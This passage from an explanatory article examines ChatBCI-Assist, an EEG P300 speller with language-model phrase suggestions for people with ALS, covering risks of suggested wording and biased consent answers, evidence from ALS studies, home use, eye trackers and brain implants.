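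Frisch and colleagues suggest that the same person with ALS may prefer little prediction early in the disease or early in the day, and whole sentences when tired, but they have not tested this with users. A setting that limits phrase suggestions would let each person decide, and *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends controls of this kind.

A model that wrote exactly like the user would not necessarily remove the conflict, because a phrase can sound just like someone and still not be what they want to say at that moment. *I, Robot?* describes how its lead author, who uses a communication aid, tuned a model on his own face-to-face messages and used it for suggestions on his everyday device. He had collected 19,764 messages from 247 conversations over seven months. The paper concludes that such a system still needs care over whether its suggestions keep up with the conversation, suit the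 social situation and leave the user in control.

### What the list puts into people's heads

Suggestions may also affect what users want to say. MindChat showed two whole sentences at a time, and a user who reads them before deciding on a message may choose one without considering anything else. The risk may be greater with a P300 speller, because planning a message competes with attending to the flashes. Users also have to make an effort to remember their own wording, while the suggested wording stays on the screen.

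The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* describes research showing that AI writing assistants can change a text's meaning as well as its style, steering revisions towards conventional meanings. However, a writer may overlook a small change in a long revised text, whereas a speller user has to attend to a short phrase for several seconds.

Hong and colleagues' improvising task is closer to how people use a speller. The suggestions led one volunteer to write about home decor magazines, so they can determine what a message is about. But none of the volunteers had a message to convey, so the task does not show how often this would happen to someone who is thirsty or in pain.

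To test this directly, researchers could give people a situation to describe, such as a severe ache in one leg, and have them say their message aloud before typing it. Half would see mostly mild phrases on the keys and half mostly strong ones. If the people shown mild phrases more often reported discomfort instead of pain, the phrases on the keys would have changed the content of their messages.

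A defender of the system can reply that people who use communication aids have long relied on words prepared by or with others. Many devices store ready-made phrases, and hardly anyone would deny that a person who plays a stored greeting has greeted someone. Frisch and colleagues note that some users prepare scripts before social occasions. Some may also want a familiar partner to suggest words during a conversation, as long as they make the final choice.

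This comparison supports the argument, but users can check a script at leisure before they need it, whereas they have to judge a language model's new phrases in seconds. A helper who finishes someone's sentence can watch their face and ask, "Is that what you meant?" A speller needs an equivalent check, such as a SEND key and enough time to read.

Suggestions can also widen the range of things a person says. When a friend asked Smith for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose an AI-generated reply that proposed a bouquet of carrots. According to Tangermann, Smith told this story himself and called the idea creative and funny. Although he recognised the idea as a good one and decided to send it, his friend might still want to know where it came from, because people judge a joke partly as a sign of its maker's wit.

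### Water, pain and consent

How much it matters who chose the words depends on what the listener will do with them. If the model turns "I want water" into PLEASE POUR ME A GLASS OF WATER, it adds politeness, but the carer brings water either way. A single "please" hardly matters, but if a blunt or playful person sounds equally polite in every request for years, other people see less of their personality. *From Neurons to Conversation* therefore recommends preserving a user's own vocabulary and tone. The longer phrase can also add an unwanted detail, since someone who drinks through a straw may not want a glass.

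The change from "I am in pain" to I AM UNCOMFORTABLE is more serious. A carer may move a pillow for discomfort but give medicine for pain. The error is also hard to notice because a person in pain is uncomfortable, so the user can truthfully accept the phrase even though it leaves out the most important fact.

The listener can often fix this faster than the user can. If the carer asks, "Are you in pain?", the user can select YES. The phrase and the answer take two selections, or 21 seconds, compared with two minutes for spelling the original sentence. The speller could also show phrases of different strength side by side, such as I AM UNCOMFORTABLE, I AM IN PAIN and THE PAIN IS SEVERE. Frisch and colleagues propose a separate mode for talking to doctors, with predictions that help users say exactly what they need.

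Consent to treatment requires the most caution. Suppose a doctor asks whether the user agrees to a feeding tube, and the screen shows only YES and NO. The computer stops flashing when one answer reaches a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If both answers start equally likely, the EEG evidence has to favour either one by 19 to 1.

Now suppose that a language model, having seen many agreeable replies to doctors, gives YES a starting probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1:

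evidence needed for YES = 19 ÷ 9 = 2.1 to 1

evidence needed for NO = 19 × 9 = 171 to 1

The system could then record consent after a single flash of YES with a fairly high score, enough to triple its odds, but it would need far stronger evidence to record a refusal. Longer answers can go wrong in the same way, because I AGREE and I DO NOT AGREE differ by only two short words. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists negation, names and unusual expressions among the cases where an interface must preserve an improbable choice that matters to the user.

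For such questions, the speller should therefore give both answers the same starting probability and hide all suggested phrases. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends asking for confirmation of high-impact messages. The doctor could confirm the answer by asking the reverse question, "Would you prefer not to have the tube?", so that a person who agrees to the tube has to select YES the first time and NO the second. If each selection is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both answers will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. In the other 18%, the answers will contradict each other, and the doctor will know to ask again.

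Repeating the question helps catch wrong keys, but not misunderstanding or pressure. Valid consent requires the patient to understand the treatment and choose freely, and some people with ALS have cognitive impairments that affect their decisions. The doctor could ask what would happen without the tube and let the patient answer without suggestions. Spelling LOSE WEIGHT takes 11 selections, or just under two minutes, and gives the doctor evidence of understanding that a ready-made I UNDERSTAND cannot.

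## Whether the result carries over to people with ALS

Nobody yet knows how ChatBCI-Assist will cope with the real limitations of people with ALS, Łysoń writes, and he would not call it a clinical breakthrough. Expecting it to help them anyway takes an argument with several steps:

1. Healthy volunteers typed faster with the tuned model than with a dictionary.
2. People with ALS produce a P300 that the computer can use.
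3. They can look at the screen and attend to a key for long enough.
4. The tuned phrases fit what they want to say.
5. So they would type faster too.

The Rutgers experiment supports only the first step of the argument. Research on older P300 spellers is relevant to the next two steps, and there is hardly any evidence on whether the phrases fit. Even if the whole argument holds, the comparison is with a dictionary on the same speller, not with the eye tracker that most candidates already own.

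### The P300 in people with ALS

In *A P300-based brain-computer interface for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Nijboer, Sellers and colleagues, 2008), six people used a six-by-six grid on 12 days. They made 1.2 selections a minute, and 62% were correct. In a second phase, four people wrote their own messages at 2.1 selections a minute with 79% accuracy. At that rate, a user who corrects every error gets a correct letter about every 49 seconds. The P300 stayed stable over 40 weeks, which matters because ALS gets worse over time.

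Such averages can be misleading. In a larger study, *Brain-computer interface (BCI) evaluation in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, McCane, Sellers and colleagues (2014) tested 25 people. Seventeen averaged 92% accuracy, and the other eight averaged 12%, too low to communicate. The overall average was 66%, but nobody scored between 36% and 71%.

All eight people who failed had vision problems, such as double vision, drooping eyelids or involuntary eye movements. The severity of paralysis did not explain the difference, since 11 of the 17 successful users were severely disabled. Most people with ALS therefore seem to have a usable P300, but with only 25 people in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who can use such a speller runs from about 48 to 83%.

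A usable response may still look different from a healthy person's. *Assessing the Impact of Population Data Domain Differences on Transfer Learning* (2025) tested whether recordings from other people could shorten calibration for spellers used by people with ALS. Training a neural network on recordings from people without ALS made the results worse. A classifier trained on the ten Rutgers volunteers therefore may not shorten calibration for patients, and each patient will probably need their own calibration.

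Lower accuracy would slow typing, but the tuned model might keep its advantage over a dictionary. If a selection takes 10.46 seconds and accuracy falls from 95% to 79%, the accuracy in Nijboer and colleagues' second phase, the time per correct selection rises from 11.6 to 18.0 seconds. Typing would then be 36% slower, and ChatBCI-Assist would drop from 19.7 to about 12.7 characters a minute. Typing with the dictionary would slow by about the same proportion, so the tuned model would still be nearly twice as fast.

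The advantage might even grow, because each avoided selection saves more time when selections are slow, as SpeakFaster's results suggested. Predicting that patients will type faster with the language model than with a dictionary is therefore safer than predicting any specific typing speed.

### Looking straight at the key

In *Does the "P300" speller depend on eye gaze?*, Brunner, Joshi and colleagues (2010) found that seventeen healthy people did considerably worse with a P300 speller when they weren't looking at the letter they wanted. They used a letter grid both while looking at the letter and while keeping their eyes on a cross in the middle of the screen and attending to the letter from there. For years, many researchers had assumed that the speller would work wherever the user was looking, as long as the user attended to the right key.

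There are two likely reasons. First, letters away from the centre of vision are blurred and crowded by their neighbours, so it is harder to notice when the right one flashes. Second, a flash at the centre of vision evokes a strong early response in the visual areas of the brain. The forerunner's 700-millisecond window included this early response as well as the P300, so part of the signal is lost when a user can't look at the key.

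This weakens the case for offering the cap to people who can no longer use an eye tracker, but the two devices fail for somewhat different reasons. An eye tracker needs a clear view of the pupil to measure where the eye is pointing. A drooping eyelid can hide the pupil, and a small, constant drift can move the measured point onto the next key. With a P300 speller, the user only has to keep the key close enough to the centre of vision to see it flash, because the speller doesn't measure gaze direction. Someone with slow or slightly inaccurate eye movements might manage that.

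*A brain-computer interface for long-term independent home use* (Sellers, Vaughan and Wolpaw, 2010) describes a 51-year-old scientist with ALS who could no longer use conventional aids. He used a visual P300 speller for more than two and a half years, and its accuracy stayed at about 83%. But the eight people who failed in McCane and colleagues' study had the kinds of eye problems that also make eye tracking difficult. Some people can use a visual speller but not an eye tracker, and nobody has measured well how many there are.

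Spellers with flickering keys, such as MindChat, might extend that group. Jain and colleagues write that this method relies on attention instead of eye movement and still works in people whose eye muscles are paralysed. That is encouraging for choosing between a few well-separated options, but a screen with 40 keys is much harder because the user has to single out one blurred key among several close neighbours.

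### Sound, touch and the completely locked-in state

People in the completely locked-in state can't reliably control any muscle, including those of the eyes, so a screen of flashing phrases is of little use to them, however good the phrases are. But the P300 doesn't depend on sight, and several teams have built systems that use sound or touch instead.

Kübler, Furdea and colleagues (2009) replaced the flashes with spoken numbers in *A brain-computer interface controlled auditory event-related potential (P300) spelling system for locked-in patients*. The numbers 1 to 5 stood for the rows of a letter grid and 6 to 10 for the columns. To choose a letter, the user listened for its row number and then its column number. Four severely paralysed patients all did better than chance, but they were less accurate than with a similar visual speller and found it hard to concentrate.

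Suggested phrases would be awkward in such a system because a user can glance at ten keys but has to hear ten phrases one after another. At two seconds each, just hearing the list would take 20 seconds, while three phrases and NONE OF THESE would take about eight. With the shorter list, the right phrase would have to be among the first three, and spelling it by ear would take many minutes, so a model tuned to common needs could be very valuable.

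*Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients* (Guger, Spataro and colleagues, 2017) tested a system based on touch, with vibrating devices on the wrists of nine locked-in and three completely locked-in patients. Patients silently counted the pulses on one wrist to answer yes and on the other to answer no. Two of the three completely locked-in patients could answer questions this way. Confirming such results takes many questions, because a person who guesses has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right.

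Brain-computer interfaces have a poor record with people who are completely locked in. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain-computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, reviewed 35 patients with different degrees of paralysis, and none of the seven who were completely locked in had achieved even basic communication. A 2017 paper in *PLOS Biology* reported yes-or-no answers from four such patients, based on blood flow in the brain, but the journal retracted it in 2019. The clearest case of a completely locked-in person writing whole sentences used implanted electrodes. ChatBCI-Assist's results give no reason to expect its present design to work for these patients.

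### From the laboratory to the home

In a laboratory, engineers fit the cap, check the signal and end the session before the volunteer is exhausted. Wolpaw, Bedlack and colleagues (2018) studied use without engineers present in *Independent home use of a brain-computer interface by people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. They trained patients and their carers to use a P300 system, which the patients then used at home for up to 18 months, and collected usage data over the internet.

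| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 42 |
| Tested with the speller | 37 |
| Able to use it | 28 |
| Received it at home | 27 |
| Completed training and used it independently | 14 |

Twelve people left because they died or their disease progressed rapidly, and six because they lost interest. The 14 people who used the system independently were a third of those who had agreed to take part. They used it mainly to communicate and rarely had technical problems, and patients and carers judged that its benefits exceeded the burden. Wolpaw and colleagues concluded that such systems best suit people who are severely disabled but otherwise in stable health.

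These results are better than they look, because nine of the 42 people could not use the speller and illness took more than nine others out of the study. A faster system might have kept some of the six who lost interest, but it would not have helped the other two groups.

Home use also shifts work to carers. Carers of the scientist with ALS learned to place the cap, add conductive gel and start the system, while researchers recalibrated it over the internet. MedPath's *Telehealth Implementation of Brain-Computer Interface* describes a study of whether untrained carers can do this with remote help. It states that BCIs have made only limited progress from laboratories to homes and need to become much easier to set up. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brain-computer Interface Commercial Readiness* lists a trial with up to eight users and a team of support participants in different roles.

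Set-up time reduces the advantage of a faster speller. Suppose fitting and checking the cap takes 20 minutes and the user then writes 200 characters. Typing takes about 10 minutes at ChatBCI-Assist's copying speed and 19 minutes at the 10.5 characters a minute estimated for the dictionary. With set-up, the totals are 30 and 39 minutes, so a system that types nearly twice as fast finishes only 1.3 times as fast. The gain is larger if the user wears the cap all day, but then the gel has to stay moist and the cap comfortable against a pillow or headrest.

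### Whether the phrases fit

The volunteers in the Rutgers experiment were given the sentences to type, so nobody with ALS has yet tried to say something of their own with the tuned model. Tuning helps most with common requests for care, but these can also be handled in other ways, for example by a carer who asks a yes-or-no question or already knows the routine.

The scientist in Sellers and colleagues' study used his speller to run his research laboratory and to e-mail colleagues, friends and family. A model tuned to care needs would not have helped him much with a note about an experiment. One man with ALS and a speech implant produced more than 183,000 sentences in nearly two years, according to UC Davis Health (2026). They averaged about 11 words, far longer than GIVE ME WATER. He could speak much faster than a P300 user can type, and people with slow devices may limit themselves to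 essentials. But if slow typing is the reason, a faster device should lead them to write more messages about other things, which the tuning fits less well.

Developers could check this before building anything. They could ask people with ALS for permission to test the tuned and untuned models on messages they have already written with their eye trackers, and count how often each model offers a phrase the writer would have accepted. Privacy is an obstacle, but ChatBCI-Assist's model runs on a local computer, so the test could run on each participant's own machine and only the counts would need to be shared.

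### Compared with an eye tracker

People who type by eye usually look at a key on the screen until the computer accepts it. In *Fast gaze typing with an adjustable dwell time*, Majaranta, Ahola and Špakov (2009) let 11 beginners shorten this time as they improved. The beginners averaged 6.9 words a minute in the first session and 19.9 in the tenth. At the conventional five characters a word, that is about 35 and 100 characters a minute.

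These people were also healthy, so their speeds can reasonably be compared with those of the Rutgers volunteers. Even in their first session, they typed nearly twice as fast as the 19.7 characters a minute in ChatBCI-Assist's copying test, and somewhat faster than its 30.7 in semantic spelling. With practice, they reached about five times the copying speed.

People with ALS can be much slower than that. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) lists slow typing and fatigue among the problems of existing aids. Still, eye tracking did better than a P300 speller when *Usability and workload of access technology for people with severe motor impairment* (Pasqualotto, Matuz and colleagues, 2015) compared them directly. People with severe motor impairments used both to control the same internet browser. The eye tracker had a higher information transfer rate, and users found it easier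 to use and less mentally demanding.

A tuned language model wouldn't change this order by itself, because developers can also use it with an eye tracker, as SpeakFaster's developers did with theirs. Someone whose eyes still work well is probably better off getting better suggestions on the device they already have. ChatBCI-Assist makes more sense when eye tracking has become unreliable or tiring and the person can still see a flashing key.

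### The CHOICE study

A new study will let people with ALS choose between a BCI and their own eye tracker. Cognixion, a Californian company that makes a wearable BCI, announced in November 2026 that it was asking which option people "actually choose at home". According to the trial's ClinicalTrials.gov record (NCT07871071), summarised in The Priority Review's *Cognixion enrolls 30 adults with ALS in NIH-funded brain-computer interface study* (2026), the study is planned for 30 adults whose speech is significantly affected. Over 12 weeks, each will have their own eye-tracking device, the company's BCI with a head-worn augmented-reality display, and the same BCI with an ordinary screen. Participants will be assigned an option in some sessions and choose one in others.

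The main outcome is how many minutes a day participants voluntarily use each option, which the devices record automatically. The study also measures communication rate, accuracy, workload, quality of life and the burden on carers. An earlier Cognixion trial mainly assessed the speed of information transfer and the headset's usability, according to ALS News Today's *Cognixion seeks ALS patients for clinical trial of BCI headset*. Voluntary use is a better test of whether a device is worth the trouble, because people can leave it off if they find the cap uncomfortable or the phrases annoying.

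A slower device can record more minutes of use for the same amount of writing. Writing 300 characters takes half an hour at 10 characters a minute, but only five minutes at 60. Minutes of use therefore need to be read together with the communication rate. Use also depends on when a trained carer can be present, which sessions require, and people may use a new device more in the first few weeks.

To enter the study, participants must have used an eye-tracking device for at least 30 days or be evaluating one. They must also be able to keep their eyes open for 30 minutes and give a reliable yes or no without the study device. These rules protect participants, who must be able to accept or refuse each session, but also exclude people who are completely locked in and probably many who have already given up eye tracking. Even if most participants prefer their eye tracker, the BCI could still be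 useful to the people excluded.

Cognixion makes the device and sponsors the study, and the principal investigator works for the company. Recording use automatically limits possible bias in the main outcome. The study began recruiting at one site in Santa Barbara, and its record lists April 2028 as the expected completion date for the main measurements. Because it will test Cognixion's device, it can show whether people with ALS want a wearable BCI at home, but not whether the Rutgers model makes one faster.

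### A test that would settle it

According to the Rutgers release, carried by Targeted News Service, ChatBCI-Assist could help people with ALS and other impairments communicate faster and with less effort. Łysoń gives no date, number of participants or comparison device for the planned trials.

A decisive trial would need two groups of people with ALS, perhaps 30 in each. One would include people who can type comfortably with an eye tracker, and the other people who have trouble with eye tracking but can still see the screen. Researchers would assess everyone's eye movements, vision and cognition at the start, and would report results for everyone who enrolled, including anyone whose calibration failed.

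The first part would test typing speed. Each person would use the same P300 speller with a dictionary, the untuned model and the tuned model, each on a different day and in random order. Adaptive stopping would be on throughout. Another trial, listed by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, already has participants try an EEG headset, an eye tracker and other aids in random order, so this design is practical. Participants would write their own messages. A listener would then say what they had understood, and the participant would confirm or reject it with their usual yes-or-no signal.

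In the second part, participants would keep the speller at home for three months alongside their usual aid. For those whose eye tracker had failed, that might be a partner who reads out letters and watches for a signal. People with a working eye tracker would get the same tuned model on it, so that neither device had better suggestions. The main outcome would be the number of confirmed messages a day with the speller and with the usual aid. Anyone who could not use the speller or gave it up would be given a speller count of zero. Researchers would also record how long the carer spent on set-up.

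If the tuned model beat the dictionary in the first part, the Rutgers result would carry over to people with ALS as a gain in typing speed. The trial would show that the system is worth having only if people with failing eye control also communicated more with it at home than with the aid they already use. Typing could easily get faster without people communicating more, for example if the phrases saved many selections but the carer rarely had time to put on the cap.

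## What is gained and lost by avoiding surgery

Electrodes implanted in the brain are an alternative to the cap for people who can no longer rely on an eye tracker, but they require surgery. In 2026, researchers reported that two people with ALS had communicated through such implants faster than the healthy volunteers typed with ChatBCI-Assist.

### What "non-invasive" means

A BCI is non-invasive if all its sensors stay outside the body, so nobody has to cut the skin or open the skull to place them. ChatBCI-Assist is non-invasive because its electrodes rest on the scalp. A BCI with electrodes on the surface of the brain is invasive, even if they never enter the tissue.

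The term "non-invasive" describes only where the sensors are. Such a device can still be expensive, tiring to use or impossible to move, and one of the best non-invasive recording methods needs a room-sized scanner.

### Why electrodes in the brain record more

When a nerve cell fires, it produces a voltage pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode next to the cell can record this spike at tens or hundreds of millionths of a volt. The voltage falls steeply with distance, and a scalp electrode is a centimetre or more away, behind fluid, bone and skin. Bone also conducts electricity poorly, which weakens the currents and spreads them sideways. Each scalp electrode therefore records a blend of signals from millions of cells.

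Most of these signals cancel out. Suppose an electrode is above a million cells that each contribute one unit, and 1% of them are active in step. The signals from those 10,000 cells add up to 10,000 units. The other 990,000 cells are active at random moments, so their total is typically about 995 units, the square root of their number, and so the scalp recording mostly reflects the 1%. The P300 is detectable because many cells take part in it at about the same time.

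The differences between two attempted finger movements are much finer. Neighbouring cells in the same small patch of brain fire in different patterns for each movement, and these patterns merge on the scalp. An implant can record these patterns separately. The speech system described in UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) uses 256 electrodes to record the activity of single cells in a region that coordinates speech.

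This is why, with an implant, the computer can detect what movement the user is attempting, whereas with a cap it usually has to flash the keys and wait for a response.

### Typing and speaking with an implant

The BrainGate typing system, developed at Mass General Brigham and Brown University, displays a QWERTY keyboard. Each letter corresponds to one finger and one movement (up, down or curled), so ten fingers give 30 combinations. The user attempts the movement, a neural network converts the brain signals into characters, and a language model corrects the text. Two people with paralysis used the system where they lived, and calibration took as few as 30 practice sentences, according to Brown University.

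One participant reached 110 characters a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) puts this at 81% of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone. The other reached 47 characters a minute. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, the faster participant had a spinal cord injury and the slower one had ALS. The widely quoted record is therefore more than twice the speed this system has achieved for someone with ALS. Two participants are too few to tell whether the disease explains the difference.

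Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS, received his implant in 2023 and has used the UC Davis speech system at home. When he tries to speak, the computer displays the words and then reads them aloud in a digital version of his former voice. He can also move a cursor to send e-mails and browse the internet. Over nearly two years he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced close to two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute.

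In controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got more than 99% of words right. If errors were independent, about nine in ten 11-word sentences would have no errors (0.99¹¹ = 0.90). Everyday use was harder. Harrell rated 79% of his sentences as correct or mostly correct and repaired another 13%, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). UC Davis Health's figure of 92% accurate or mostly correct sentences appears to combine the two. About one sentence in twelve was neither mostly correct nor repaired, which matters much more when the sentence is about medicine than in a chat with a friend who can ask again.

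The main advance was in independence, not speed. Pat Bennett, who also has ALS, had already reached 62 words a minute with an implant in research sessions (Stanford Medicine, 2023). Harrell, too, depended on researchers to set up his system for the first 280 days. They then taught his carers to do it, and he could use it whenever he wanted.

In November 2026, the UC Davis team reported further results, which The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) described shortly before they were presented at a conference. The researchers translated the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into intelligible speech. A 58-year-old trained singer, who had gradually lost their voice to the disease, sang a musical scale. Singing a scale is much simpler than holding a conversation, but control of pitch would let a speaker turn a statement into a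 question or make a remark sound ironic, which text on a screen does poorly.

### The speeds on one scale

The table below counts five characters as one word and includes two older implant results for context. In the 2017 paper *High performance communication by people with paralysis*, a woman with ALS used an intracortical brain-computer interface to answer questions by moving a cursor from letter to letter. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* describes a later case in which a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury imagined writing letters with a pen.

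| System and user | Characters a minute | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBCI-Assist, copying, healthy volunteers | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| Implant with cursor, woman with ALS | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| ChatBCI-Assist, keeping the meaning, healthy volunteers | 30.7 | 6.1 |
| BrainGate typing, participant with ALS | 47 | 9.4 |
| Implant with imagined handwriting, spinal cord injury | 90 | 18 |
| BrainGate typing, participant with spinal cord injury | 110 | 22 |
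| UC Davis speech system, man with ALS | 280 | 56 |

ChatBCI-Assist is now roughly as fast as an implant was in 2017, which is impressive for a cap. But Harrell's implanted speech system is 9 to 14 times as fast. At ChatBCI-Assist's 30.7 characters a minute, his two million words would have taken more than 5,400 hours to type. He used his system for 3,800 hours in total, including time spent listening and reading.

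The comparison is uneven in ways that favour different sides. ChatBCI-Assist's volunteers were healthy, and people with ALS would probably be slower, so the real gap may be wider. But the ChatBCI-Assist speeds are averages for ten people, while the BrainGate speeds are the highest that each of two participants reached. Researchers also choose implant users carefully and work with them for months or years.

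The task also matters. The Rutgers volunteers were given sentences to convey, whereas Harrell and the woman in the 2017 study expressed their own thoughts. Deciding what to write takes time, and the 2017 study counted some of that time.

In the implant systems, the user attempts every letter or word and the language model mainly corrects mistakes, whereas ChatBCI-Assist's model supplies whole phrases. This difference matters when a message is hard to predict, such as the 27-character "Ask Saoirse to come at four". The BrainGate participant with ALS could type it in about 34 seconds at 47 characters a minute. It would take up to 4.7 minutes on a P300 speller with 10.46 seconds per selection if none of the suggestions helped.

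### Reading finger movements from outside the head

Meta's Brain2Qwerty tries to decode typing without an implant. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recorded 35 healthy, skilled typists in Spain with EEG, magnetoencephalography (MEG) or both. MEG measures the magnetic fields that currents in the brain produce. Bone distorts these fields much less than it distorts the currents that reach EEG electrodes.

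The participants read a sentence one word at a time and then typed it from memory, without seeing the letters they typed. For each key press, a neural network guessed which key was pressed, using the recording from 0.2 seconds before the press to 0.3 seconds after it. Another network used the rest of the sentence to refine these guesses, and a language model corrected the result.

In the version published in *Nature Neuroscience*, the average character error rate was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder. That is about 9 errors with MEG and 20 with EEG in a 31-character sentence. The preprint reported slightly higher rates of 32% and 67%. Error rates in the preprint varied widely between participants, but the highest average for any participant with MEG, 45%, was still below the lowest with EEG, 61%.

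EEG can still be useful for typing despite these results, because a P300 speller needs much less information from the signal. Its computer has the time of each flash, looks for the same response every time and can repeat the flashes. With Brain2Qwerty, the typist presses each key once, at a time they choose, and the computer has to distinguish the movement for B from the movement for V. When Brain2Qwerty was wrong, it tended to pick a key close to the right one, which suggests that it relied mainly on signals for finger movement and not on the words the person had in mind.

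Decoding movement could be much faster, since the user would not have to wait for flashes. The participants typed 152 characters a minute, but this was their manual typing speed. The table above excludes it because the first version of Brain2Qwerty could not produce text in real time. It could decode a sentence only after the participant had finished typing it, and it needed the timing of each key press as input.

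Meta announced a second version in June 2026. Nine new volunteers typed about 22,000 sentences, each spending ten hours in an MEG scanner. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that the system got 61% of words right on average, and 78% for the best participant. Other non-invasive methods had reached 8%. The new version no longer relies on a hand-built procedure for finding each key press. Meta says it can decode in real time, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it cannot.

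The gap to implants remains large. An average of 39% of words were still wrong, compared with 1.6% for the faster BrainGate participant, and each volunteer had typed about 2,400 sentences instead of 30. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, found that each doubling of the data improved accuracy by about the same amount. They expect more data to close part of the gap. But each further gain takes twice as much recording as the one before, and ten hours in a scanner is already a lot to ask of someone with ALS.

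### Why paralysed people cannot use it yet

The scanner is one obstacle because it is not wearable and metal easily disturbs it. Lévy and colleagues had to replace the springs in their keyboard and exclude one participant's recording because of a metallic component. A powered wheelchair or a ventilator would probably interfere far more. Newer magnetic sensors work at room temperature and may fit into a helmet, and The Decoder reports that Meta's tests suggest half the sensors would work nearly as well as the full set. A portable version is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it can decode typing at a patient's bedside.

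The more basic problem is that the system learns by comparing brain recordings with the keys a person pressed, and people who can press keys accurately have little use for it. Lévy and colleagues suggest that it might suit people with a degenerative disease who can still move. Someone recently diagnosed with ALS could record many hours of typing and use the decoder later. But brain signals may change as the disease progresses, and the decoder would have to work without the movements it was trained on.

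They also propose asking people to imagine typing. Both BrainGate participants learned to type by attempting to move fingers they could not use normally, which shows that attempted movements can replace real ones. But their implants recorded those attempts at close range. Brain2Qwerty's recordings include the moments after each key press, when a healthy typist feels the finger move and touch the key. Some of the useful signal may come from that sensation. If so, the system would do worse with people who only attempt the movement.

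### Risk, upkeep and cost

Lévy and colleagues point out that implant surgery can cause bleeding in the brain and infection, and that implants are difficult to keep working over long periods. Harrell's decoder remained accurate for nearly two years, which is encouraging, but he is only one person. The wires of his system leave the head through metal pedestals in the skin, which need regular cleaning. If he wanted to stop, removing the electrodes would take another operation, whereas a person who dislikes a cap can take it off.

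An EEG cap may take a carer as long to set up each day as an implant, and users of either need help. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, by Harrell and Card, Harrell describes how his wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the pedestals and plugs him in. He then calibrates the implant system for about five minutes. Implants also need technical upkeep. According to ScienceBlog, the BrainGate typing decoder drifts over days and weeks and has to be recalibrated.

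The cap has a clear cost advantage because EEG equipment is relatively cheap, while an implant requires an operation, hospital care and years of specialist support. Prices cannot yet be compared because patients cannot buy either system. US law limits both BrainGate's typing system and the UC Davis speech system to research. The BrainGate2 trial is still enrolling, but most people with ALS will not live near a trial centre or meet the entry conditions. If ChatBCI-Assist works for patients, clinics could offer it to many more people because it would not require a neurosurgeon.

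### Who might choose which

Much depends on how much a person wants to write. The surgical risk is the same for someone who makes a few requests a day as for someone who talks for hours, but the time saved is not:

| Words a day | ChatBCI-Assist, copying speed | BrainGate typing, participant with ALS | UC Davis speech system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 500 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 53 minutes | 9 minutes |

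A person who mainly needs to ask for water, pain relief or a change of position would spend about 12 fewer minutes a day communicating with the speech implant than with the cap. That is a weak reason for brain surgery, especially if the person is frail or has little time left. The cap would suit them well if they can see the flashing keys and the tuned phrases fit their needs. It also suits anyone who does not want an implant, no matter how fast the implant is.

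Harrell's case is different because he works part-time and was reaching the point where almost no one could understand him. He writes that people with ALS have "a different calculation of risk". Before the implant, he could not keep up with a conversation. Now he reads to his daughter and helps her with problems at school. At four to six words a minute, he could answer her questions but not join in while she and a friend are talking. The case for an implant is strong for someone with a similar life who is stable enough for surgery and has reliable help at home.

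For people who are completely locked in, an implant may be the only realistic hope of writing sentences, but the evidence is still very limited.

People who try the cap first can still get an implant later, but they may become too ill for the operation if they wait. ALS weakens the muscles used for breathing, which makes anaesthesia more dangerous. Anyone considering both options therefore has reason to ask about surgery early, even if they start with the cap.
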